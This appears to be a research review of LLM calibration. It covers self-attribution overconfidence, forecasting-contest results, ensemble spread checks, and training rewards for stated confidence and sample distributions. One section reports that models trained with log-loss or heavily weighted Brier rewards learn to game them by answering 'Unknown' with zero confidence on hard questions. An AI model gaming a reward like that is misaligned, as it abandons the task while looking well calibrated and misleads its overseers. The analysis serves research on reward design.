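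Each model judged all four options for every MMLU question, so accuracy was the same in both conditions. Attributing the answer to the assistant raised average confidence by 16 percentage points when measured by token probability, 18 by stated percentages and 27 by phrases. Calibration error rose by 10, 18 and 26 points, respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher for answers attributed to it. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, with average increases of 7 to 20 points.

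A model that is right 70% of the time has some reason to put extra trust in an answer it chose. But here the researchers had put every option in the assistant's message, including options the model would never have chosen, so attributing an answer to the assistant was no evidence that it was correct. Sycophancy can't explain the result either, because a sycophantic model would have been more confident in the user's answers.

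The experiment changes the prompt and not the training, so it doesn't show when the bias arises or how much it contributes to the difference between base and tuned models. It does suggest that presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though much of it remains. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure used, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options came from the assistant, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

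## Forecasts of events that have not yet happened

A model can't have memorised the result of an election held after its training data ends, whereas it may have seen the answers to exam questions in training. Part of the uncertainty is in the world, as with a coin toss, because voters can still change their minds.

To avoid waiting for outcomes, most researchers use events that happened between the end of the model's training data and the experiment. A model that searches the web might then find the result in a later article. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a pipeline to detect such leaks. They also tested their system on open prediction markets, where people bet on events that haven't been decided.

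### Two kinds of spread

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times whether a governor will win re-election. If she asks for a yes or no, the model might say "yes" seven times. If she asks for a probability, it might say 70% every time. These answers have no scatter, but each one expresses considerable doubt about the result. If the model instead said 50% in five runs and 90% in the other five, the average would still be 70%, but the standard deviation would be 20 percentage points. That scatter shows how much the forecast depends on the run, whereas the model's uncertainty about the event is expressed in the probabilities it states.

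Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared the two ways of asking on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Llama-3.3-70B's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.157, counting only the event itself, so that always saying 50% scores 0.25. When the model instead reasoned and then answered yes or no, the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" scored 0.265, which is much worse. A forecaster who was equally accurate but always certain would have scored 0.274, so nearly all the token probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1. The token probabilities still ranked events by likelihood about as well as the stated ones did. Dai and colleagues explain that reasoning tends to commit the model to one side before it answers. Sampling many lines of reasoning would probably give a less extreme frequency of "yes", because some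 would reach the opposite conclusion.

Some of the variation between forecasts comes from randomly sampling the final number. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) avoids this by averaging every probability the model might write, weighted by its token probability. Forecasts can still vary between runs because of differences in what the model reads and how it reasons.

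### What averaging removes

Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while the squared error of their average forecast, 0.7, is 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is exactly the variance between the runs. In general,

average squared error of the runs = squared error of their average + variance between runs.

If the event doesn't happen, averaging reduces the squared error by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.49. If ten runs all give 70%, averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

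Alur and colleagues built a system that searches for news before it forecasts. On ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets, averaging ten runs lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Averaging this many runs is expected to lower the score by nine tenths of the variance between runs, so the improvement implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. On a larger set of market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

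Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.1 and news search, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs cut the Brier score by 6.6%, from about 0.152 to 0.142, which implies that the runs' forecasts scattered by about 10 percentage points. In *CHAIN* (2026), by contrast, averaging about five runs of DeepSeek-V3 produced only small improvements across eight datasets.

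Averaging can't remove errors that every run shares. Yuan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 how likely each event was not to happen, and how likely each outcome was in sets where exactly one must occur. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, or of all the outcomes in a set, should add up to 100%, but often they didn't. Averaging ten runs reduced these inconsistencies by 42%. If they had come only from independent random variation, averaging would have removed about 90% of their squared size. Much of the inconsistency therefore recurred from run to run.

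### How meteorologists check an ensemble

Each run in a weather ensemble predicts the outcome itself, such as tomorrow's temperature. In an ideal ensemble, the real temperature behaves like one more run. If the runs have variance σ², the outcome also varies by σ² around the true mean, and the average of *N* runs varies around it by σ²/*N*. Adding the two gives the spread-error relation:

expected squared error of the ensemble average = σ² × (*N* + 1) / *N*.

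If ten forecast runs have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, their average should typically miss by about 2.1 degrees. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses this relation between spread and error as a test. If the errors are larger than the spread implies, the ensemble is too narrow or biased. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025) warns that matching the relation is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast.

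An ensemble's spread can match its error on average but still be wrong on particular days. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) checks for this by sorting forecasts by spread, dividing them into equal groups and comparing spread with error in each group. The measured spread of a small ensemble depends partly on chance, and *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows that this weakens the measured link between spread and error in European forecasts for the weeks ahead. Studies that run a language model only five or ten times have the same problem.

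A rank histogram shows whether the spread of the runs is too narrow or too wide. The forecaster sorts the runs from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. Four runs leave five possible positions: below all four, in one of the three gaps, or above all four. If the outcome behaves like a fifth run, each position is equally likely.

Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 degrees. The table shows where it would fall on 100 days, on average, for three ensembles of four runs.

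| Runs drawn evenly from | Below all | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Above all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 degrees | 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| −5 to 15 degrees | 9 | 25 | 32 | 25 | 9 |

The narrow ensemble gives a U-shaped histogram. On 50 of the 100 days, the temperature is outside the range the runs can reach, which adds 25 days to each end. On the other 50 days, the temperature behaves like one more run, which adds 10 days to every position. An ensemble that is too wide gives a hump-shaped histogram, and one that is consistently too cold has too many outcomes above all its runs. However, *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that neither rank-based checks nor the spread-error relation is enough to establish reliability.

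For a numeric forecast, the continuous ranked probability score measures accuracy and spread together. It is the average distance from the runs to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two runs. If the runs are 10 and 14 degrees and the outcome is 13, the average distance to the outcome is 2 degrees. Two runs picked at random, with the same run allowed twice, are also 2 degrees apart on average, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. Lower scores are better, and for a single run the score is the absolute error. Leaving out pairs that use the same run twice gives the fair version for small samples. The score also equals the total Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "below 11 degrees".

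These checks work for a language model if each sample is a possible outcome, such as a value for next month's inflation rate, but not if each sample is a stated probability. The outcome of a yes-or-no event is coded as 0 or 1, which is nearly always outside the range of the stated probabilities, so the histogram would be U-shaped even for a perfect forecaster. Ten forecasts of 70% have zero variance, but if they are calibrated, their expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

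### Whether scatter predicts error

A model's forecasts could still vary more between runs on questions where they are worse. Dai and colleagues tested this by ranking questions by that variance. Higher variance generally went with a higher (worse) Brier score, although the link weakened among the most variable questions. The models' stated confidence in their forecasts was a much noisier predictor of the Brier score.

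Some of the link between scatter and error would exist even if scatter added no information beyond the average forecast. Runs that put an event at about 3% have little room to differ, and if they are calibrated, their expected Brier score is about 0.03. Runs at around 50% can differ widely, and their expected score is 0.25. The average forecast alone would predict much of the error. A stricter test would compare questions with the same average forecast but different amounts of scatter.

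In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) compared disagreement with error in 928 forecasts of asset returns over about three months. The forecasts came from his company's system, which gives Gemini models seven different sets of instructions for investment research. The average error rose from 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement to 21.1 in the quarter with the most. But the error from predicting no change also rose, from 9.9 to 21.2, so disagreement was greatest for assets whose prices were hard for anyone to predict.

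Past volatility predicted forecast error better than disagreement did. The quarter of forecasts for the least volatile assets had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement. After controlling for volatility and a few other factors, Ramdowar found no clear link between disagreement and error. The data cover only four overlapping periods, and volatility's advantage almost disappears without one of them. The study also varied the instructions, so the results might differ for repeated runs of a single prompt.

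### Results from forecasting contests

Language models now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

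For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, as Wilson explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). If the professionals gave the outcome 70%, a deficit of 20 points means the bots gave it about 57%, and a deficit of 0.26 points means they gave it 69.8%. The score is a difference in log loss, so it reflects both calibration and knowledge.

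A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. Averaging forecasts guarantees a squared error no higher than the members' average, but adding weak forecasters can make a strong team less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result when comparing models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the margins of error overlap.

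### Hedging and overconfidence

Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, although tuning might be expected to make them too extreme. For instance, it gave 60% when about 85% was warranted. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds of each averaged forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than they got from averaging.

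Alur and colleagues suggest that RLHF causes the hedging, but they don't test this against an untuned model. Averaging could also cause it. Suppose two runs start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two pieces together justify about 84%. Human superforecasters haven't been through RLHF, but their predictions also improved with a multiplier, and the best one was 1.72. The best multiplier for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so RLHF may still explain part of its hedging.

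The hedging didn't reappear in the newer test by Yuan and colleagues. Platt scaling, the same type of correction, made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7% worse. If tuned models generally hedged, the correction should have helped there too.

Without access to news, models tend to be overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 points for Qwen3-235B.

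Nel's headline calibration errors are much larger, reaching 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but they probably result from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the events happened, yet 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right. It was probably giving its confidence in whichever answer it chose, "yes" or "no". If so, it was overconfident by about 15 points.

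Access to news can greatly change how accurate a model's forecasts are. On 64 live markets that soon closed, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A calibrated forecaster's expected score cannot exceed 0.25, so the forecasts made without search were far too extreme given how little the system knew. Whether a stated probability is too cautious or too extreme can therefore depend on whether the model has read the latest news.

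A correction fitted to one set of questions may fail on another. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to earlier questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. On later questions from those sites, it cut Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.079. On questions from Kalshi, the same method raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allows for such differences by fitting a separate adjustment for each source of questions. Its tests on past events may still overstate how well this works, because forecasts of the same event made on other dates could remain in the data used to fit the correction.

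## Training models to sample or state calibrated probabilities

A correction fitted after training can fail on new kinds of question, so some researchers change the training itself. They either reward a model for stating its confidence accurately or train it to sample answers with the right probabilities. Researchers can also use these methods to test how much the training objective matters. If changing only the reward removes a model's overconfidence without changing its accuracy, the overconfidence wasn't an unavoidable result of what the model knew.

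### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer followed by a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% gets a reward of 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A model that states 100% gets 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. If the reward were for correctness alone, both statements would average 0.60, so training would not favour the accurate one.

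The squared term is a Brier score, which is proper, so the best confidence to state is the true chance *p* of being right. The average reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The two-town model therefore does best by always naming the larger town with 60% confidence, for an average reward of 0.36. Sampling the towns 60/40, with the correct confidence for each, averages only 0.28. The reward encourages accurate statements of confidence but still favours samples that always agree.

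Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the training examples, so the model often lacked the information to answer.

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
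|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment.

According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA it lowered the calibration error because accuracy rose by 23 points. Stated confidence also rose, from about 93% to 100% if the models were overconfident at every level. This confidence was useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for training with the confidence reward.

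The model trained with the confidence reward also had instructions to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Giving the other model these instructions only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Without them, the model trained with the confidence reward still had an error of 0.09. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the reward.

Damani and colleagues measured calibration at temperature 0, with one answer per question, so these results don't show how often repeated answers would agree. In a separate check, they sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Each question had only one right answer, so the total should be at most 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

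### When giving up earns more than trying

Log loss is also proper, but it can't replace the Brier score in this reward because it would sometimes favor deliberately wrong answers. A right answer would earn 1 + log *q* and a wrong one log(1 − *q*), using natural logarithms. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly reports 60% confidence would earn an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

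A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it. As the chance of being right approaches zero, the reduction in log loss per unit of further decrease grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed reward. The confidence score therefore has to be bounded. Its weight also has to be small enough. For example, doubling the Brier penalty makes the expected reward with honest confidence *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%.

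*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that models learn to exploit such rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on HotpotQA with passages removed. A question's difficulty (easy, medium or hard) depends on how much of the necessary information remained.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
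| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score or log loss alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated, so calibration error alone wouldn't reveal that the model was not attempting an answer. Relative to ordinary training, the doubled Brier score hurt performance most on the hard questions, where the model gains the most by giving up.

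An incentive to give up doesn't always lower accuracy. On the BigMath set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another set of mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. With log loss at a weight of about 0.19, the model did not visibly exploit the incentive. At that weight, keeping stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5% would remove the incentive.

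The same study gives more direct evidence that the reward determines stated confidence. It compared eight rewards that don't make giving up worthwhile. Some penalise overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the opposite. Across three models and several datasets, the trained models' average bias mostly followed the order expected from the penalties, and the reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The one exception was a model that often failed to format its answers properly.

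### Confidence values that training seldom tries

Even with a good reward, a model can learn only from the confidence values it samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems. The stated values clustered at a few high numbers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

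They trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly moved between a few familiar confidence values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

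The cause is similar to the one that Sinha and colleagues describe for rare answers. In each update, the change in a confidence value's logit is proportional to

probability of stating it × (its average reward − the model's average reward).

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other two. Stating 40% gets a much higher reward on average, but because the model rarely states it, its logit rises only about one thirteenth as fast as it would if the model stated the two values equally often.

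As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the targets are 80% for those 30 and 30% for the other 20, which average 60%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

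Wang and colleagues found that starting from CalibSFT reduced calibration error and raised the AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tested. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, the average calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others, mostly factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly on both sets. CalibSFT alone also greatly reduced calibration error, but on the non-mathematical benchmarks it lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also report improvements when they measured confidence by the agreement between sampled answers, although their main results concern stated confidence.

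### Several answers in one response

A model can also express its uncertainty by listing several possibilities. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, an MIT group trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in each response and rewarded it for each correct one. A second version also stated its confidence in each answer, and the group subtracted the average squared error of the three confidences from its reward.

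The clearest test used DDXPlus, a dataset of patients' symptoms in which several diagnoses can be acceptable. The table compares three ways of getting three diagnoses from models with no confidence reward. The gains are in the average number of correct diagnoses per set, not the share. (The written definition divides by three, but some of the study's results for programming exceed 1, so they can't be shares.)

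| Training and method | Correct diagnoses per set | Accuracy of top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained to give one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained to give three answers | 0.79 | 42% |

Most of the gain in correct diagnoses came from the training, since asking for three answers without it added only 0.05. But the loss of top-answer accuracy already appeared when the single-answer model had to list three answers. This suggests that the format causes at least part of the loss and that the new objective might not contribute to it. On programming problems, by contrast, multi-answer training raised the accuracy of the first answer from 29% to 49%.

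Listing the answers together also saved computation, because separate samples tend to repeat much of the same reasoning. On DDXPlus, three answers took an average of 677 tokens in one response and 1,191 in three separate ones. Across 30 diagnoses per patient, the multi-answer model gave about eight different ones and the single-answer model about four. Part of this difference arises because each multi-answer response had to contain three distinct diagnoses.

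Adding the confidence reward reduced the calibration error for the top diagnosis from 0.16 to 0.01. On the HotpotQA questions with missing passages, however, multi-answer training with this reward still gave an error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer training. The researchers attribute this to a strong tendency for the three confidences to add up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of the answer sets contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been much lower. Reinforcement learning didn't overcome this tendency, and in the work by Wang and colleagues it also left confidence clustered on a few values.

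### Rewarding outcomes that are too rare

None of these rewards makes the frequencies of separate samples match a target. Scoring a group of samples by how far their frequencies are from the target, and giving every sample that score as its reward, provides no training signal with GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and ten samples contain nine A's and one B. The distance is 0.2, so every sample gets a reward of −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so subtracting it leaves zero for every sample, and the model doesn't learn that B was too rare.

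Arabi and colleagues solve this with what they call the witness advantage, which gives each sample its own reward:

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other samples with that outcome).

For each A in the example, eight of the other nine samples are also A, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.89) = −0.38. For the single B, none of the other nine samples is a B, so the reward is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. GRPO then subtracts the average reward, −0.28, which leaves about −0.10 for each A and 0.88 for the B, so training makes B more likely. The count excludes the sample being scored because including it would push the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes.

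Before the average is subtracted, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target. Subtracting the average slightly favours more concentrated distributions, but this effect shrinks as the group grows. With the groups of 64 used in the experiments, it shifts the best distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

The method still needs some variation among the samples. If every sample in a group is A, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero again. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 choice, it favored one answer by about 2.5 million to 1. At those odds, only about one group in 39,000 would contain the rarer answer, so a model that has collapsed this far would probably need supervised examples first.

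Arabi and colleagues tested two simpler rewards. One split 256 samples into four subgroups and compared their scores. This gives a signal, but the median distance on most training targets started and ended at 0.55. The score has the same flaw as an uncorrected Brier score, since even a perfect model's samples would miss the target by chance. The other reward recorded only whether an outcome was too common or too rare, not by how much. It worked about as well as the full method except for rare outcomes. An outcome that should appear once in 1,000 samples would become more likely until it appeared about once in 90.

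In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 80 distributions described in prompts, then tested on five families of distributions not included in training. The distances below exclude the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
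| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage did best here without harming the model's other abilities, but the remaining distance is large. Supervised training was more accurate on new settings of families the model had practised, with a distance of 0.094 compared with 0.161.

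In a further experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from an urn and on opinion surveys. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences. When the model had to infer the probabilities from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country, instead of reading them in the prompt, training still removed 56% to 69%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. Even in this harder version, the target is the distribution of a population or a random draw, not the chance that the model's own answer is right.

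### Fine-tuning on random draws

Baldelli and colleagues used supervised training to teach 12 tuned models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to sample from mathematical distributions. Each prompt named a distribution and asked for one random number. In the "soft" version, they calculated the correct probability of every next token and trained the model to match it. For instance, if numbers beginning with 4 have a total probability of 30%, the model should give 4 a 30% probability as the first token. In the "hard" version, they drew numbers from the distribution and trained the model on them with ordinary log loss.

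Both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, on new settings and on 12 distribution families that weren't in the training data. The hard version uses the same kind of loss as the supervised fine-tuning that made OLMo-2 a worse sampler, so log loss can either worsen or improve sampling, perhaps depending on how much the examples vary.

The improvement carried over to some requests in ordinary language. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Baldelli and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B put 80% of its probability on Wednesday when asked for a random weekday. After training, the top answer had about 40%, which is still uneven. The four most common cities made up 74% of Gemma-3-27B's answers before training and 15% or 24% afterwards, depending on the version. Across 102 such requests, the share of distinct answers rose in eight of the 12 models but fell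 in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

After training, GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct responses to open-ended prompts, but its score for useful variety fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets and to 2.6 with hard ones. When models had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, training made the positions more even in most models. But in seven of them, soft-target training also reduced the number of questions in a usable format.

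The clearest loss was in arithmetic, on a 100-problem version of GSM8K. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on numbers without reasoning made models more likely to give short answers. On a wider set of ability tests, the original model had the best overall score in eight of the 12 cases, but most of the larger models improved with at least one version of the training. Soft-target training didn't make ordinary text harder to predict for 11 of the 12 models, so it didn't just flatten every token's probabilities, as a high temperature would.

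### Tests on facts

Calibration fine-tuning and the witness advantage both train models to produce requested distributions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared sample frequencies with accuracy on factual questions, using four models tuned with DPO or RLHF.

Fitting a temperature on multiple-choice questions reduced one tuned Llama-3.1 model's calibration error on similar questions from 0.178 to 0.022. When the training data came from a different domain, temperature scaling raised the error to 0.251.

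The CALM method fine-tunes a model while learning a separate scaling factor and shift for every token in the vocabulary. One part of the training adjusts these factors and shifts to increase entropy on held-out prompts, and the other adjusts the model's weights to keep log loss low on the training answers. More entropy isn't always better, and the first part doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. The researchers therefore chose the training settings with the lowest calibration error among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy.

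On multiple-choice questions from a new domain, CALM reduced the Llama model's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.105 and Mistral-7B's from 0.335 to 0.082. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

For open questions, they trained on PopQA, tested on TriviaQA and compared each answer's share of the samples with its accuracy. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Nearly all of this gain came from Mistral, whose error fell from 0.074 to 0.037, and Vicuna-7B, whose error fell from 0.142 to 0.111. The other two models hardly changed.

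The methods differ both in what they improve and in the kind of uncertainty that researchers have tested.

| Method | What improved | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for stated confidence | Words | Facts and mathematics |
| CalibSFT before reinforcement learning | Mainly words | Facts and mathematics |
| Multi-answer reinforcement learning | The list in one response and its stated confidence | Diagnoses, facts and programming |
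| Witness advantage | Samples | Stated distributions, urns and opinions |
| Calibration fine-tuning | Samples | Requested random draws |
| CALM | Token probabilities and, in two of four models, samples | Multiple-choice and open factual questions |

The strongest evidence that the training objective determines a model's confidence therefore comes from what models say about facts. The largest improvements in sampling come from tasks that ask the model for random output. Xie and colleagues' supervised fix also worked on facts, but it was tested on token probabilities rather than on what models say. Sinha and colleagues tested their rescaled rewards only for their effect on variety.

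## How to measure earned confidence and overconfidence separately

After tuning, a model's answers can agree with each other more because the model has learned more, because it has become overconfident, or both. An analyst can separate the two by comparing the spread of the model's answers with the spread its accuracy would justify. The calculation below illustrates this using standard scoring-rule identities and invented numbers.

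### Splitting a fall in spread

Let spread be 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the chance that two samples differ, and for a calibrated model it is also the expected Brier loss. Suppose a calibrated base model chooses between two answers and gives its favoured one 60%. Its spread is

1 − (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.480.

After tuning, the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 95%, but that answer is right only 75% of the time. Recalibration lowers that probability to 75%.

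| Model | Probability of favoured answer | How often it is right | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 60% | 0.480 |
| Tuned, after recalibration | 75% | 75% | 0.375 |
| Tuned, as sampled | 95% | 75% | 0.095 |

The spread fell by 0.385. Of this, 0.105 (0.480 − 0.375), a little over a quarter, is earned because the model became more accurate. The other 0.280 (0.375 − 0.095) is excess concentration.

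Comparing Brier losses gives a different picture. The base model's expected loss is 0.480, and the tuned model's, with its probabilities as emitted, is

0.75 × 2 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 2 × 0.95² = 0.455.

The loss fell by only 0.025, because a penalty of 0.080 for miscalibration cancelled most of the 0.105 gain. This comparison shows that the tuned model's distribution is a slightly better forecast as it stands. Splitting the spread measures how much of the new agreement the model's accuracy supports. Acting on the tuned model's probabilities without recalibrating them adds 0.080 to the loss, so the excess concentration of 0.280 shouldn't be read as the added loss.

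The choice of score affects whether tuning appears to have improved the forecast, but it has little effect on the share of the fall in spread that was earned. When spread is measured by entropy, it falls by 0.685 bits, of which 0.160 bits, or 23%, is earned. This is close to the 27% from the Brier version. But expected log loss rose from 0.97 to 1.14 bits even though the expected Brier score improved, because log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily.

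Recalibration removes 0.080 of the tuned model's loss and leaves 0.375. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls these two parts calibration error and refinement error.

If the base model isn't calibrated, the analyst has to recalibrate it too. Suppose its favoured answer gets 60% of the samples but is right 70% of the time. Its recalibrated spread is 0.420, and the fall of 0.385 now has three parts: 0.060 from correcting the base model's underconfidence, 0.045 from greater accuracy, and the same 0.280 of excess concentration. Measured accuracy justifies the first two parts, but only the second comes from better answers.

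Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show that measuring changes from an uncorrected starting model can be misleading. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, the starting model was right 57% of the time but gave its chosen letter an average probability of 96%. Because confidence had so little room to rise, the raw calibration error grew by only 0.015. They then corrected the starting model with a temperature of about 10.5 and applied the same temperature to the final model. Measured this way, the final model was 5 points overconfident, though its accuracy had barely changed.

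Raw calibration error can also hide a shift toward underconfidence. When half the training answers were reference answers, the raw error fell by 0.072, but the model had become 19 points underconfident when measured from the corrected start.

The same experiment shows that spread can fall with little or no gain in accuracy. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's generated answers fell by 60%. Sumit and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on each answer twice, and partly to sampling the answers with top-p filtering. In a single run without either, entropy stayed flat.

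*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that match images with text. It compares a model's entropy on each image before and after the model adapts to new data. Where entropy fell, confidence often rose more than accuracy did, and larger drops in entropy went with larger gaps between the two.

### The measurement step by step

For language models, the measurement could run as follows.

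1. Choose at least 1,000 questions that each have one checked answer, and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Give the base and tuned models the same questions with the same worked examples. Draw 100 samples per question in separate calls, at temperature 1 and without top-k or top-p filters.
3. Group the answers to each question by meaning. Use one rule for both models, and don't tell the judge which model wrote which answer.
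4. Use 50 samples to choose the most common answer and the other 50 to measure its share. Mark the chosen answer right or wrong.
5. On one half of the questions, fit a curve for each model that maps the share to accuracy. Apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.
6. Calculate each model's average spread before and after recalibration.

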